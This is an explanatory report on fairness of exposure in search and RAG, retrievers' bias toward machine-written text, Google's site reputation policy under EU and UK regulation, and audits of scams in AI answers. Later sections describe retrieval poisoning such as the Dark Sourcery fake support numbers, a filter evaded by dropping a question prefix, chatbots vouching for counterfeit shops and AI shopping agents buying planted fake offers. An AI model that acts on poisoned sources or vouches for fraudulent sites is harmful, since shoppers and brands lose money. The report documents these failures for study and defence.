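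The total exposure of ten links is fixed at 4.54, so everything the hostile page gains comes from honest producers. The page that was first loses 0.37. The page that was tenth drops off the list and loses all of its 0.29, and the eight pages in between together lose the remaining 0.34.

The formula is a convention, and real attention also depends on how the results look. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that visually distinctive results draw more attention than expected for their rank. A fraudster with an eye-catching title could therefore get more attention than the table shows.

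### Fairness to individuals and to groups

*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) illustrates the problem with six job applicants. Each applicant's relevance is the share of employers who would find them suitable. It is 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 for the three men, and 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75 for the three women. The probability ranking principle puts all the men first. By the exposure formula, the women then get 45% less exposure on average than the men (the paper gives 30%), although their average relevance is only 0.03 lower.

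Singh and Joachims let the system vary the order from one search to the next. A document's exposure is then the average exposure of the positions it might occupy, weighted by how often it occupies each. They define fair allocation between groups in several ways. Demographic parity gives both groups the same average exposure. Another makes each group's average exposure proportional to its average relevance, and a third makes average clicks proportional to average relevance. In a version of the job example, demographic parity lowered the ranking's value to employers by only 0.4%.

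A ranking can be fair to groups but unfair to individuals. The women as a group may get their proper share of exposure while the third woman gets far less than the first, who is barely more relevant. Individual fairness applies the same test to every document. In 2018, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum proposed a version called equity of attention, in which each document's exposure over a series of rankings should be proportional to its relevance. If two pages have relevance 0.80 and 0.79, the better one should come first about 51% of the time. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes a weaker condition, which requires only that a more relevant document get no more exposure per unit of relevance than a less relevant one. Always ranking the better page first fails even this test, because the better page gets 1.25 units of exposure per unit of relevance and the other gets 0.80.

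TREC ran a Fair Ranking track from 2019 to 2022. In the first two years, the task was to rank scientific papers while sharing exposure fairly among groups of authors. In the last two, it was to rank Wikipedia articles for volunteer editors looking for pages to improve, and the groups included the regions of the world that the articles covered. The score for a single ranking was nDCG multiplied by attention-weighted rank fairness, which is 1 when each group's share of exposure matches a target. A ranking with 0.8 for relevance and 0.6 for fairness therefore gets the same score as one with 0.6 and 0.8, so the combined score doesn't show whether relevance or fairness was lower.

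Measures of group fairness can also disagree about the same list. Abolghasemi (2026) points out in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems* that a widely used measure, NFaiRR, scores each document separately, so a document that leans towards women cannot offset one that leans towards men. Abolghasemi's alternative, TExFAIR, measures how the whole list represents each group. It identifies groups by lists of words, so its scores may not match what readers consider fair.

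### When an answer replaces the list

In RAG, a producer's exposure depends on whether the language model receives the page, whether it cites the page and whether the reader follows the citation. If the model receives only five documents, the sixth gets no exposure, whereas in a list of links it would still get 0.36. A hostile document inserted at the top therefore pushes the fifth honest page out of the model's input, and that page's producer loses all exposure.

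Citations also depend on more than the ranking. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues call citations the key gateway from an AI answer to the original web pages. Using news articles from 2024, they found that language models consistently favoured left-leaning sources when citing.

Authorship labels can change which sources a language model cites. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, a chapter of Abolghasemi's thesis, tests how three language models cite sources when told whether a human or an AI wrote each one. Adding this information changed the quality of the models' citations by 3% to 18%, and the models favoured documents labelled as human-written. Each question had only one relevant document among those retrieved, so the study does not measure how a model would divide citations among several relevant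 ones. Abolghasemi notes that people could put authorship cues in their documents to influence the answer, and a false byline would be easy to add.

### Do retrievers favour machine-written text?

A model can cite a page only after the retriever finds it, and some retrievers rank machine-written text above human-written text with the same meaning. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) called this source bias in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had Meta's Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts from SciFact and 109,739 Wikipedia passages from NQ320K, a version of Natural Questions. The prompt was a simple instruction to rewrite the text and included no query. The retrievers then ranked the originals and rewrites together in one corpus.

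The test works only if both versions are equally relevant. Annotators compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was which. A majority judged the two versions equally relevant in all 50 SciFact pairs and in 49 of the 50 NQ320K pairs. The annotators were the researchers and their colleagues, so the check was not independent.

To measure the bias, Dai and colleagues calculated nDCG twice for each ranking, once counting only the human texts as relevant and once only the machine texts. They then calculated

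relative difference = (human score − machine score) / average of the two scores × 100%

A negative result means that machine texts ranked higher. The measure runs from −200% to 200%, so a result can look more dramatic than the underlying scores. The table shows the results on SciFact. The last two systems re-ranked the top 100 results from BM25.

| System | nDCG@1, human | nDCG@1, machine | Difference at first place | Difference over the top five |
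|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.267 | 0.210 | +24% | +7% |
| Contriever, trained on MS MARCO | 0.240 | 0.310 | −26% | −6% |
| TAS-B | 0.200 | 0.317 | −45% | −10% |
| ANCE | 0.153 | 0.247 | −47% | −14% |
| MiniLM re-ranker | 0.213 | 0.327 | −42% | −7% |
| monoT5 re-ranker | 0.197 | 0.397 | −67% | −11% |

The difference is much smaller over the top five than at first place, probably because the two versions of a text often rank close together. The bias then decides which comes first, and the one in second place gets 0.63 instead of 1. The bias may matter less often on the live web than in this test, because few human-written pages compete with a rewritten copy of themselves. But a content thief who has a language model rewrite someone's page would create that competition.

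Dai and colleagues found a similar bias among neural retrievers when ChatGPT rewrote the texts. BM25's preference for human text disappeared at the top rank, where both versions scored 0.243. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) also describes varied preferences among word-matching systems, so returning to word matching would not reliably favour human writers.

### The perplexity explanation

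Machine text usually has lower perplexity than human text, because a language model tends to choose probable words. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) proposed that this causes source bias. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several temperature settings, which control how random its word choice is. Lower temperatures produced text with lower perplexity, which the retriever ANCE scored higher. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 on all three datasets.

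Rewriting can also slightly change a text's meaning, so Wang and colleagues used a two-stage regression. The first stage predicts perplexity from whether a human or a machine wrote the text, and the second uses that prediction to explain the relevance score. Lower perplexity significantly raised the score in ten of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, but in only one of six on SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers. They call the effect "relatively weak" but argue that a small advantage is enough to change the order of two similar documents.

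The regression makes the strong assumption that machine authorship affects the score only through perplexity. If machine text also differs in structure or vocabulary, the estimated effect of perplexity includes the effect of those differences.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, used individual pairs of texts to test whether perplexity explains the bias. They measured perplexity with the retriever's own encoder and counted how often the text with lower perplexity also had the higher relevance score. If perplexity explained the bias, this rate should be well above 50%. It was near or below 50% for every model and dataset, and only 42% for Contriever on SciFact. Perplexity may still matter slightly on average, but it does not predict which of two versions will score higher.

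### Bias from training data

Xion and Nejdl also noticed that the retrievers in the original study were all trained on MS MARCO. They measured the same kind of difference at the top rank before and after that training.

| Retriever | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +20% | −26% | +18% | −23% |
| E5 | −117% | −38% | +51% | −17% |
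| AugTriever, TQGen+ version | −11% | −76% | −96% | +7% |
| AugTriever, All version | +8% | −71% | −91% | −5% |

Before training on MS MARCO, some results favoured human text and others favoured machine text. Afterwards, seven of the eight favoured machine text. Xion and Nejdl conclude that MS MARCO training consistently shifts rankings towards machine text, but three of the eight results shifted towards human text. Some of the post-training figures also come from very weak retrievers. For example, the −76% comes from scores of 0.030 and 0.067, or roughly nine successful queries versus 20.

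The training text made a large difference. Contriever reached +96% on NQ320K after training on the human-written version of the dataset and −50% after training on its machine-written version. Retrievers trained on the web could therefore become more biased against human writers as more of it becomes machine-written.

The broadest test, in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), covers 13 retrievers and 14 datasets. It measures bias as human-written texts' share of exposure in the top five results minus machine-written texts' share. Five retrievers trained mainly on relevance judgments each favoured machine-written text on all 14 datasets, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. Results were mixed for general-purpose embedding models and retrievers trained without relevance judgments. One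 general-purpose model, BCE, favoured human-written text on 12 of the 14 datasets.

This measure directly shows how much exposure producers lose. On MS MARCO, the retriever DRAGON scored −0.083, which means human texts got about 46% of the exposure and machine texts 54%. Among the five retrievers, coCondenser had the largest gap, −0.340 on the biomedical collection TREC-COVID, where human texts got 33% of the exposure.

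Huang and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from relevance training, in which the model learns to score passages that annotators marked as relevant above other passages. In MS MARCO, the marked passages have lower perplexity and slightly rarer words than the rest. Machine-written texts differ from human ones in the same way, so a retriever that uses such features as a shortcut will favour machine text. But across 57.6 million query-document pairs, the correlation between perplexity and relevance score was only −0.02 to −0.03, so perplexity is at most a small part of the shortcut.

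The retriever's vectors provide better evidence. The average difference between the vectors of machine and human texts has much the same direction across datasets, and this direction partly matches the one from unmarked to marked passages. The match doesn't show which features of the text are responsible, and Huang and colleagues present relevance training as a plausible contributor rather than the only cause.

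### Corrections and their costs

Dai and colleagues proposed correcting the bias during training. For each query, they add a penalty to the usual ranking loss:

α × max(0, score of machine version − score of human version)

If the machine version scores 0.8 and the human version 0.7, the penalty is 0.1α. There is no penalty if the human version scores higher, so a large α can make the retriever favour human text. In tests, search quality on human-written documents held steady or improved.

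Wang and colleagues' method, called Causal Diagnosis and Correction (CDC), leaves the trained retriever alone. It estimates β, the effect of perplexity on the score, from 128 examples and then calculates

corrected score = original score − β × perplexity

Because β is usually negative, the correction raises scores more for less predictable texts. With β at −0.5, a human text with a score of 10.0 and a perplexity of 3 rises to 11.5. A machine text with a score of 10.3 and a perplexity of 2 rises to only 11.3, so the human text moves ahead of it. The table shows four of their results, with bias measured by the relative difference over the top three.

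| Retriever and dataset | Bias before | Bias after | nDCG@3 before | nDCG@3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAS-B, TREC Deep Learning 2019 | −49% | −10% | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| ANCE, TREC Deep Learning 2019 | −21% | +35% | 0.694 | 0.677 |
| BERT, TREC-COVID | −40% | −18% | 0.537 | 0.459 |
| ANCE, SCIDOCS | −2% | +26% | 0.127 | 0.123 |

The correction worked well for TAS-B, but it gave ANCE a larger bias in the other direction. On SCIDOCS, ANCE had almost no bias before the correction. Most losses in search quality were below two percentage points, but BERT's loss on TREC-COVID was clearly larger.

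CDC could also help attackers, because it would probably raise the score of HotFlip's high-perplexity gibberish. A system using CDC would need some other way to keep such text out of the index, but a perplexity filter might also reject some of the human writing that CDC is meant to help.

Huang and colleagues tried two corrections based on their explanation. In the first, the passages that the retriever learns to score lower are all ones that annotators marked as relevant to other queries, so style no longer separates good examples from bad ones. The average bias shrank from −0.097 with standard training to −0.023, but search quality also fell because the retriever no longer trained on difficult near-misses.

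The second correction removes the part of each document vector that points in the machine-text direction. If that direction is (0, 1), a document at (0.8, 0.3) becomes (0.8, 0). The correction needs no retraining. Averaged over five datasets, it reduced ANCE's bias from −0.093 to −0.009 but DRAGON's only from −0.105 to −0.070. It also worked in most cases on text from a different language model, Qwen3. The tests did not include an attacker who chose wording to exploit the correction.

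### Who loses

Relevance training may disadvantage some human writers more than others. In *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*, Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) studied whether retrievers learn to treat some kinds of document as more relevant, whatever the query. They first planted such a pattern in a small training set by putting the string "[X]" in front of 90% of the relevant documents and 10% of the others. The trained retrievers had more trouble finding relevant documents that lacked the string, while BM25 was unaffected.

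Valentini and colleagues then looked for naturally occurring patterns in three strong retrievers. They used a simple classifier to estimate, from each document's vector, how likely annotators were to have marked it as relevant to any query. To measure how easy a document was to find, they averaged 1/rank over the queries it answered, counting 0 when it fell outside the top 100. For example, a document that answers two queries and ranks second for one and fourth for the other scores 0.375. On most datasets, documents with low classifier scores were harder to find, even for queries they answered.

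Longer or more specific documents might be easier to find, so the study also matched highly rated Wikipedia paragraphs with otherwise similar low-rated ones. A language model wrote queries for each paragraph. The neural retrievers still found the highly rated paragraphs much more easily, but the gap was considerably smaller for BM25.

Documents marked as relevant tended to be complete summaries of mainstream topics, whereas annotators had often left niche, fragmentary or very technical documents unjudged. A short repair guide from a specialist shop may therefore rank below an encyclopedia article that answers the question no better. Small producers probably write more of these niche pages, but Valentini and colleagues compared documents rather than the people or companies that produced them.

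An attack on one query also harms a small producer relatively more. A shop that gets all its visitors through one query could lose 37% of its exposure to a single hostile page. The same loss would barely change the total exposure of a large publisher that ranks for thousands of queries.

The evidence on non-native writers is even less direct. *ABNIRML* (2020) compared formal and informal versions of answers from an online forum and found that neural rankers react to style, but neither style was consistently favoured. Two rankers favoured formal text about entertainment, while BERT favoured informal text about family. Someone writing in a second language might also choose less predictable words, which a perplexity filter could mistake for an attack. Kumar and Sahaym counted false rejections by subject rather than by author, so their figures don't show whether this happens.

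### Equal exposure and deserved exposure

Equal exposure can reward useless or deceptive pages. Singh and Joachims show this by lowering the women's relevance in their job example to between 0.01 and 0.03. Demographic parity ignores relevance, so it still produces the same mixed ranking, and employers lose about a fifth of the ranking's value. If the groups were honest banks and fraudsters, equal exposure would send half the attention to the fraudsters.

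The usual reply is that exposure should follow merit, so a fraudulent page should receive none. This requires removing the page from the results, because even last place in a list of three brings an exposure of 0.50. Fairness by merit therefore depends on a defence that filters out hostile pages first, and that defence may remove honest ones too.

The system also has to estimate merit. Singh and Joachims assume true relevance is known, but acknowledge that real systems must use estimates that may be biased. If a ranker gives a fraudulent page 0.85 and two honest pages 0.80 and 0.79, proportional sharing gives the fraudulent page 35% of the exposure. Source bias similarly inflates the estimated relevance of machine text. Even an accurate estimate can reflect prejudice. The 0.03 gap between the male and female applicants might exist only because 3% of employers reject women, a bias Singh and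 Joachims do not try to correct.

Relevance is also too narrow a measure of merit, because a false article can be as relevant as its correction. Merit would have to include accuracy, which is harder for a search company to judge than relevance, and judging it would give the company more power over what people read.

Whether human authorship should count as merit is also debatable. Dai and colleagues note that searchers may not care who wrote a page if it is good and answers their question. They argue for favouring human writers because people who get no credit for their work may stop publishing. A search company can use the setting α in their correction to choose between equal treatment and a preference for human text, but their experiments cannot show which choice would keep more people writing.

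## Regulators' cases on demotion and fair ranking

Since 2024, Google has penalised parts of established websites, including newspapers, for hosting other companies' pages to gain a higher ranking. Google defends this as protection against spam, while publishers say it punishes a lawful way of earning money. The European Commission opened a case about this in November 2025. The dispute is about how far a search company may go against manipulation when the content itself is legal, as nobody involved alleges fraud.

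### What Google penalises

A search engine can treat a site's reputation as evidence that a new page on it is good. A discount-code page on a famous newspaper's site may therefore outrank a better one on an unknown site. Some companies exploit this by placing their pages on established sites, a practice known as parasite SEO.

Google introduced a policy against site reputation abuse in March 2024 and tightened the wording that November. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) defines it as publishing third-party pages in an attempt to abuse rankings by using the host's ranking signals. "Third-party" covers work by users, freelancers and outside companies. Hosting such work breaks the rule only when the purpose is to abuse rankings. Affiliate links, which earn the site a commission, are allowed if the site marks them properly. The November wording also removed a common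 defence, that the host had helped to produce the pages or had overseen them.

Purpose is hard to judge. A newspaper's discount codes may serve its readers and bring in money while also ranking well because of the newspaper's name. The text can be identical to what the newspaper's own staff would write, so the filters that researchers test on hostile documents would have nothing to detect. Google's human reviewers decide instead, and impose penalties called manual actions, which affect only the offending part of the site. Google notifies the owner, who can ask for reconsideration.

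### Which producers lose

In *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, Stanciuc (2026) explains that news organisations ordinarily earn income from sponsored sections and affiliate reviews, and that a manual action could remove either from search almost overnight. Google replies that its policy gives all sites an equal opportunity to rank on the quality of their content. An independent discount-code site loses visitors when a newspaper lends its reputation to a competitor, so producers on both sides have a fairness complaint.

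Google can either demote such a section or rank it as if it were a separate site. Suppose a page's score is its own quality plus a bonus for its host's reputation, and the newspaper's page competes with an independent page scoring 0.6 and a poor one scoring 0.3. These numbers are invented because Google does not publish the real ones.

| Treatment of the newspaper's page | Its score | Its place |
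|---|---|---|
| Keeps the host's bonus | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | First |
| Ranked separately | 0.5 | Second |
| Demoted | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | Third |

Separate ranking removes the advantage a page gets from the newspaper's site and ranks the page on its own quality. Demotion puts it below a worse page, which hurts both searchers and the newspaper. The argument for demotion is deterrence, since a company risks little by trying to gain the advantage if the worst that can happen is losing it.

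### The Commission's case

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 6(5) forbids gatekeepers to favour their own services in rankings and requires transparent, fair and non-discriminatory ranking conditions. Article 6(12) requires them to give business users access to their search engines on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions.

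The Commission opened its case under both articles on 13 November 2025. It said monitoring had shown "indications" that Google was demoting publishers' sites when they included content from commercial partners, according to the announcement reproduced in CDE Almería's *EU investigates Google for possible DMA breach in demoting media content*. The Commission said the policy appeared to affect a common and legitimate way of making money, and that it would examine whether the policy restricted publishers' freedom to do business. It added that opening a case does not prejudge the result. A breach can bring a fine of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover, or 20% if repeated.

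Google called the investigation misguided, but in May 2026 it offered to change the policy, according to a Commission document described in Reuters' *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026). Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) explains that since 30 August, manual actions under the policy no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein), though they still apply elsewhere. In the EEA, Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site so that it comes to rank independently. Eligible sites can also take a dispute to mediation if reconsideration does not settle it.

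The exemption depends on the searcher's location, not the publisher's. A German newspaper can therefore still lose readers in the United States, and an American newspaper keeps its ranking for searchers in Germany unless Google separates the section.

Google kept its policy on third-party content but changed what the penalties do in one region. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, welcomed this as "the repeal of this policy, which unfairly penalised publishers", Reuters reported. His view that the policy was unfair is not a legal finding. Regnier also said Google would no longer demote newspapers "solely for hosting third-party content". Google's written policy never allowed such demotions, but a decision would have had to establish whether its reviewers made them in practice.

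The Commission said it would monitor the new arrangement. Its 12-month target for finishing the case passed in November 2026, and the case does not appear to have formally closed. Publishers got much of what they wanted, but no ruling on what separates a legitimate spam policy from unfair demotion.

### A finding in a different case

In July 2026, the European Commission decided in *Case DMA.100193* (2026) that Google had breached Article 6(5) of the DMA by ranking its own services, including shopping comparison, flights and hotels, more favourably than competitors' services in Google Search. It fined Google €460 million. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, puts that at 0.13% of the turnover of Google's parent company, Alphabet, for a breach lasting 28 months. The decision concerned a different practice from the spam policy and is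 not evidence that the policy was unlawful, since a company can favour its own services and still judge spam correctly.

### How much a search company must disclose

Producers who want to follow a rule and people who want to get round it both need to know what it is. The EU's platform-to-business regulation (2019/1150) is meant to deal with both groups. Article 5 requires search engines to publish a plain-language description of the main parameters of their ranking and the relative importance of each, and to keep it up to date. The description should let site owners tell whether, and how far, the ranking considers factors such as a website's design.

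Article 5(6) exempts companies from disclosing their algorithms, or any information that would, with reasonable certainty, let someone deceive or harm consumers by manipulating search results.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing the whole regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, its package to simplify EU digital law, because newer laws overlap with much of it. The duty in Article 5 applies until the European Parliament and the Council adopt the repeal and it takes effect.

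The exception makes most sense if we separate a rule from the method of detecting violations. Telling producers not to rent out their site's reputation helps honest ones comply, but telling them which signal is used to detect rented sections mainly helps those who want to hide one. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, several filters missed far more hostile passages when the question at the front was removed, and anyone who had read a description of those filters would have known to remove it.

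### The British requirement

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone further than the EU in setting out procedures. It imposed a fair ranking requirement on Google on 17 June 2026. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, the requirement comes into force on 17 December 2026. It covers unpaid results, including those inside AI answers, but not advertisements.

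Google must rank by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. It must not consider whether a publisher advertises with Google, has other contracts with it or has refused to let its AI features use the publisher's content. It must apply the same criteria to its own services as to others, with an exemption of up to six months for testing new features.

Important changes require advance notice, and the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), the decision behind the notice, distinguishes between two kinds:

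| Kind of change | Minimum notice | The CMA's example |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers can act to avoid or reduce the effect | 30 business days | The site reputation abuse policy |
| Rankings may shift significantly and Google can explain why, but publishers have no specific response | 15 business days | The introduction of BERT |

The CMA first proposed at least 30 days for both. Some publishers wanted three to six months for major changes. Google argued that delay would expose users to spam and malware, and suggested the periods that the CMA adopted. Thirty business days is about six weeks, and a spammer who reads the notice can keep making money during that time.

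The British exception for manipulation is broader than the European one. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* let Google leave out information that "could lead to manipulation of search results", whereas the EU regulation requires reasonable certainty of harm. Almost any detail about a ranking could help a manipulator somehow. When Google withholds commercial secrets, it must tell the CMA what they are and why it left them out. The notes don't require this for information withheld under the manipulation exception, though the CMA can still demand evidence using its formal powers.

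The rules on complaints also affect producers unequally. If at least 50 publishers report harmful effects within 30 business days of a change, Google must pass the details to the CMA. Brands in the same corporate group count separately, so a large newspaper group could reach 50 almost alone, while a niche with 20 specialist shops could not. A complaint that one page merely now ranks below another does not count.

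The CMA expects Google to answer each reconsideration request about a manual action within 14 business days. The process is open to any "publisher", which means anyone who puts content on the web, so spammers can also use it and learn from the replies, though slowly. Kumar and Sahaym's simulated attacker could try 500 versions of a document against a filter. At 14 business days per reply, one website would need almost 28 years to test that many.

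The decision records publishers' concerns and sets rules for future conduct, but it does not find that Google ranked pages unfairly. Google told the CMA that it had no evidence of shortcomings in the existing complaints process.

### Publishers' content in AI answers

In December 2025, the Commission opened a separate investigation into Google under Article 102 of the EU treaty, which prohibits abuse of a dominant position. According to a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff (2025), the Commission is examining whether Google used web publishers' pages and YouTube videos for its AI search services without fair compensation or consent, and whether privileged access to this content put rival AI developers at a disadvantage. These are allegations unless the Commission adopts a decision, and such cases have no legal deadline.

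Publishers have also made their own antitrust complaint about AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's two main forms of AI answer. The European Publishers Council, in *Leading European publishers welcome European Commission’s DMA decision against Google for self-preferencing*, welcomed the July decision as recognising that equal treatment must extend to these features. But it cites a statement that Google has proposed applying the same principles to them. Rijo notes that AI Overviews are not part of the finding.

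Britain's CMA imposed a publisher requirement on Google on 3 June 2026. Google must let publishers withhold their content from its generative AI, give them figures on how users engage with their content in AI answers, and take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly. It may not lower a publisher's ranking for using these controls.

Opting out could also weaken security. Defences such as RobustRAG work best when many independent pages support the true answer. If reputable publishers withdraw their pages on a subject, a fraudster needs fewer hostile pages to outnumber the rest.

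### Written rules and learned preferences

Regulators can check a written policy far more easily than a neural ranker. A ban on considering whether a publisher advertises is clear enough when a person writes the criteria, but a trained model learns tendencies that nobody specified. Some retrievers, for example, tend to rank machine-written text higher. It is an open question whether such a ranker uses "objective" criteria. Several companies asked the CMA to define "objective" or tie it to standards that outsiders could verify, but the CMA considered its plain meaning clear enough.

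The notice duty would not settle the matter either, because for a change like BERT, Google would have to explain what it was changing and why, but not reveal the signals behind the scores. The public versions of both regulators' decisions omit confidential material. They also do not give the rate at which reviewers wrongly penalise lawful sections, which would show how much the protection harms honest producers.

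Lost traffic is also poor evidence of a penalty. Google warned in 2024 that a section of a site could lose visitors because Google's systems had begun to rank it separately. General updates make the cause of a loss even harder to identify. One spam update reached every language and location on 18 August 2026, less than two weeks before the European change (Rijo, 2026, *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*).

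Because of the change, the same page can now be penalized for a searcher in Boston but not for one in Berlin, so comparing its two positions could help show how much a manual action affects ranking. The comparison would be imperfect because Google may also have separated the section in Europe, and the competing pages vary by country. Researchers would also need publishers' help, since Google tells only the site's owner about a manual action.

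## Audits and incident reports from live search

The newspapers that Google penalised had agreed to host other companies' pages, but some criminals break into trusted sites and add their own pages to exploit the sites' ranking. Audits and incident reports provide evidence of what searchers then see. Auditors send a chosen set of queries to a live service and count the bad results to estimate a rate for queries of that kind. An incident report can establish that something happened, but not how often it happens.

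### Spam in ordinary results

Bevendorff and Wiegmann (2024), in *A Longitudinal Investigation of SEO Spam in Search Engines*, tracked product reviews on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. They collected results for 7,392 queries every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Higher-ranked pages were on average more optimised, carried more affiliate marketing and showed signs of lower text quality. 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* quotes their conclusion that most high-ranking reviews used affiliate marketing and that "significant amounts are outright SEO product review spam". Large spam campaigns got through on every search engine in the study.

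An affiliate link does not make a review dishonest. The study also does not prove that search engines reward optimisation as such, since a site that already ranks well has more reason to add affiliate links. Bevendorff and Wiegmann found the line between harmless content and spam increasingly blurry, and they expected generative AI to blur it further. Their data end before Google's 2024 policy on site reputation, so the findings are a baseline rather than a description of search today.

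A later audit, *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), crawled Google's results several times and scored the quality of the websites in them. Average quality changed little after the three core updates and two spam updates that Google completed during the study, although the average could hide changes for particular queries. Google had placed a warning banner above some poor sets of results. By the third crawl the banner was gone, but many of the same queries still returned low-quality sites, so Google had probably dropped the warning without fixing the problem.

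Scores for whole websites can miss fraud, because a scam page on a hacked university site would count as a result from a good source.

Repeating such audits may now be harder, because an automated audit could record results that no ordinary searcher sees. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade press reports that since September 2026 Google has served altered results to programs it suspects of tracking rankings, replacing the tracked sites with social media and forum sites. One tracking company found this in 8% of its pages, and another put the figure at 5% to 20%, depending on the provider.

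### Risky shops in AI answers

In September 2026, Podqi, which sells counterfeit protection to brands, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity on 151 brands, from small labels to Lululemon and Birkenstock. The questions included which websites are best for buying the brand, whether it ships internationally, and what its regional websites are (Landymore, 2026, *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, drawing on a report in The Verge). Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*).

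Podqi found risky sites in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall. It counted a site as risky if it impersonated a brand, appeared to sell counterfeits or was an abandoned web address. An abandoned address may be harmless today, but if a fraudster takes it over later, a chatbot that still recommends it will send shoppers to a scam.

Of the 9% of answers that included a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned the shopper about it. About 5% of all answers therefore recommended a risky site. ChatGPT warned the shopper in 24% of its answers that included a risky site. If the three chatbots gave equal numbers of answers, which fits the overall rate, Perplexity and Gemini together warned in only about 3% of theirs.

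Risky sites appeared most often in answers to questions about regional sites and international shipping, where 16% of answers included one. In one such answer, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official Stüssy shop and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones, perhaps because the web has fewer genuine pages about a small brand. When a shopper buys from a risky site instead, the small brand loses the sale and may also get the complaint when nothing arrives.

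Podqi chose the questions, decided which sites were risky and sells a remedy, so its rates need independent confirmation. The rates also do not measure how many people clicked or lost money. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% to 7%. Filters may have improved, or some of the shops may have disappeared. Google and OpenAI replied that they were still improving accuracy and protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its strong results in independent tests and conceded that no service is perfectly accurate.

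When an AI agent does the shopping, it may pay before any person has looked at the site. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) tested nine models over 6,156 shopping runs. The models bought a plainly fake offer in 37% of the runs, and Claude Opus was the only one that never did. The test planted the offer, so the 37% figure measures how often the models accept such offers, not how common they are on the web.

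### Malicious links and wrong numbers

Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* uses a narrower definition than Podqi's. Netcraft, which also sells protection against online fraud, asked AI search assistants questions such as how to access an account with a given brand. Of 2,905 answers, 1.7% contained a malicious link. Of the 20,706 links in those 2,905 answers, about 58 (0.28%) were malicious. Attackers controlled these addresses, so the assistants had not simply made them up. Perplexity again had the worst results.

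Searchers faced comparable risks long before AI answers. *Explaining poisoned SERP* (Rijo, 2026), a history of the practice, cites the security firm Websense, which found malicious links among the top 100 results for 22.4% of the Google searches it tracked from June 2010. That is far higher than the 1.7% in Netcraft's test, but the AI answers in that test had only about seven links each. If each of 100 links had a 0.28% chance of being malicious, independently of the others, about 24% of such lists would contain at least one. The comparison is rough because the two firms used different queries and malicious links tend to cluster, but it suggests that AI answers are not obviously more dangerous per link. However, readers see all the links in an AI answer, whereas few people ever looked at the 80th search result.

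Phone numbers are harder to check than links because a number carries no brand name. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* covers 178 prompts about brands and seven models. The models gave a number for 91% of prompts, and 36% of the numbers did not match the brand's customer service page. Third-party sites, which may list outdated numbers or be open to scammers, made up 59% of the cited sources. A wrong number is not necessarily fraudulent. Seer, a marketing agency, also reports 64% accuracy overall but 68% for the least accurate model, which is possible only if the two figures measure different things.

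Which?, a consumer organisation with no security product to sell, put 40 questions to six AI tools under controlled conditions and found inaccurate, unclear and risky advice. The questions covered finance, law, health and travel, so the result supports a general concern about reliability but does not show how often fraud occurs.

### Fake support numbers

The broadest incident report, published in September 2026 by Israeli security researchers Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, describes a scheme called Dark Sourcery, according to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026). Automated campaigns were posting false customer service numbers for airlines, travel platforms and banks on government and university websites and on social networks. They added thousands of posts every day and disguised the numbers to get past filters.

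People who asked ChatGPT, Gemini or Google's AI Overviews about a cancelled flight or a branch's opening hours received an official-looking phone number for a professional-sounding call centre, which offered help with ordinary tasks and charged far more than the official rates. Deleting the posts behind these answers did not end the problem, because the AI systems still drew on archived copies.

The researchers' detection system found active attacks on 374 brands, but the share of answers with a false number and the total loss are unknown. Most of the affected companies the researchers contacted replied that the problem was not theirs to fix because nobody had breached their systems. Google classed the report as "out of scope" for its bug bounty programme, which does not mean that Google tolerates the posts.

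OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Answers do vary, but that is a reason to repeat the test many times. If 5% of searchers get a false number, someone who tries the query ten times still has a 60% chance of never seeing it.

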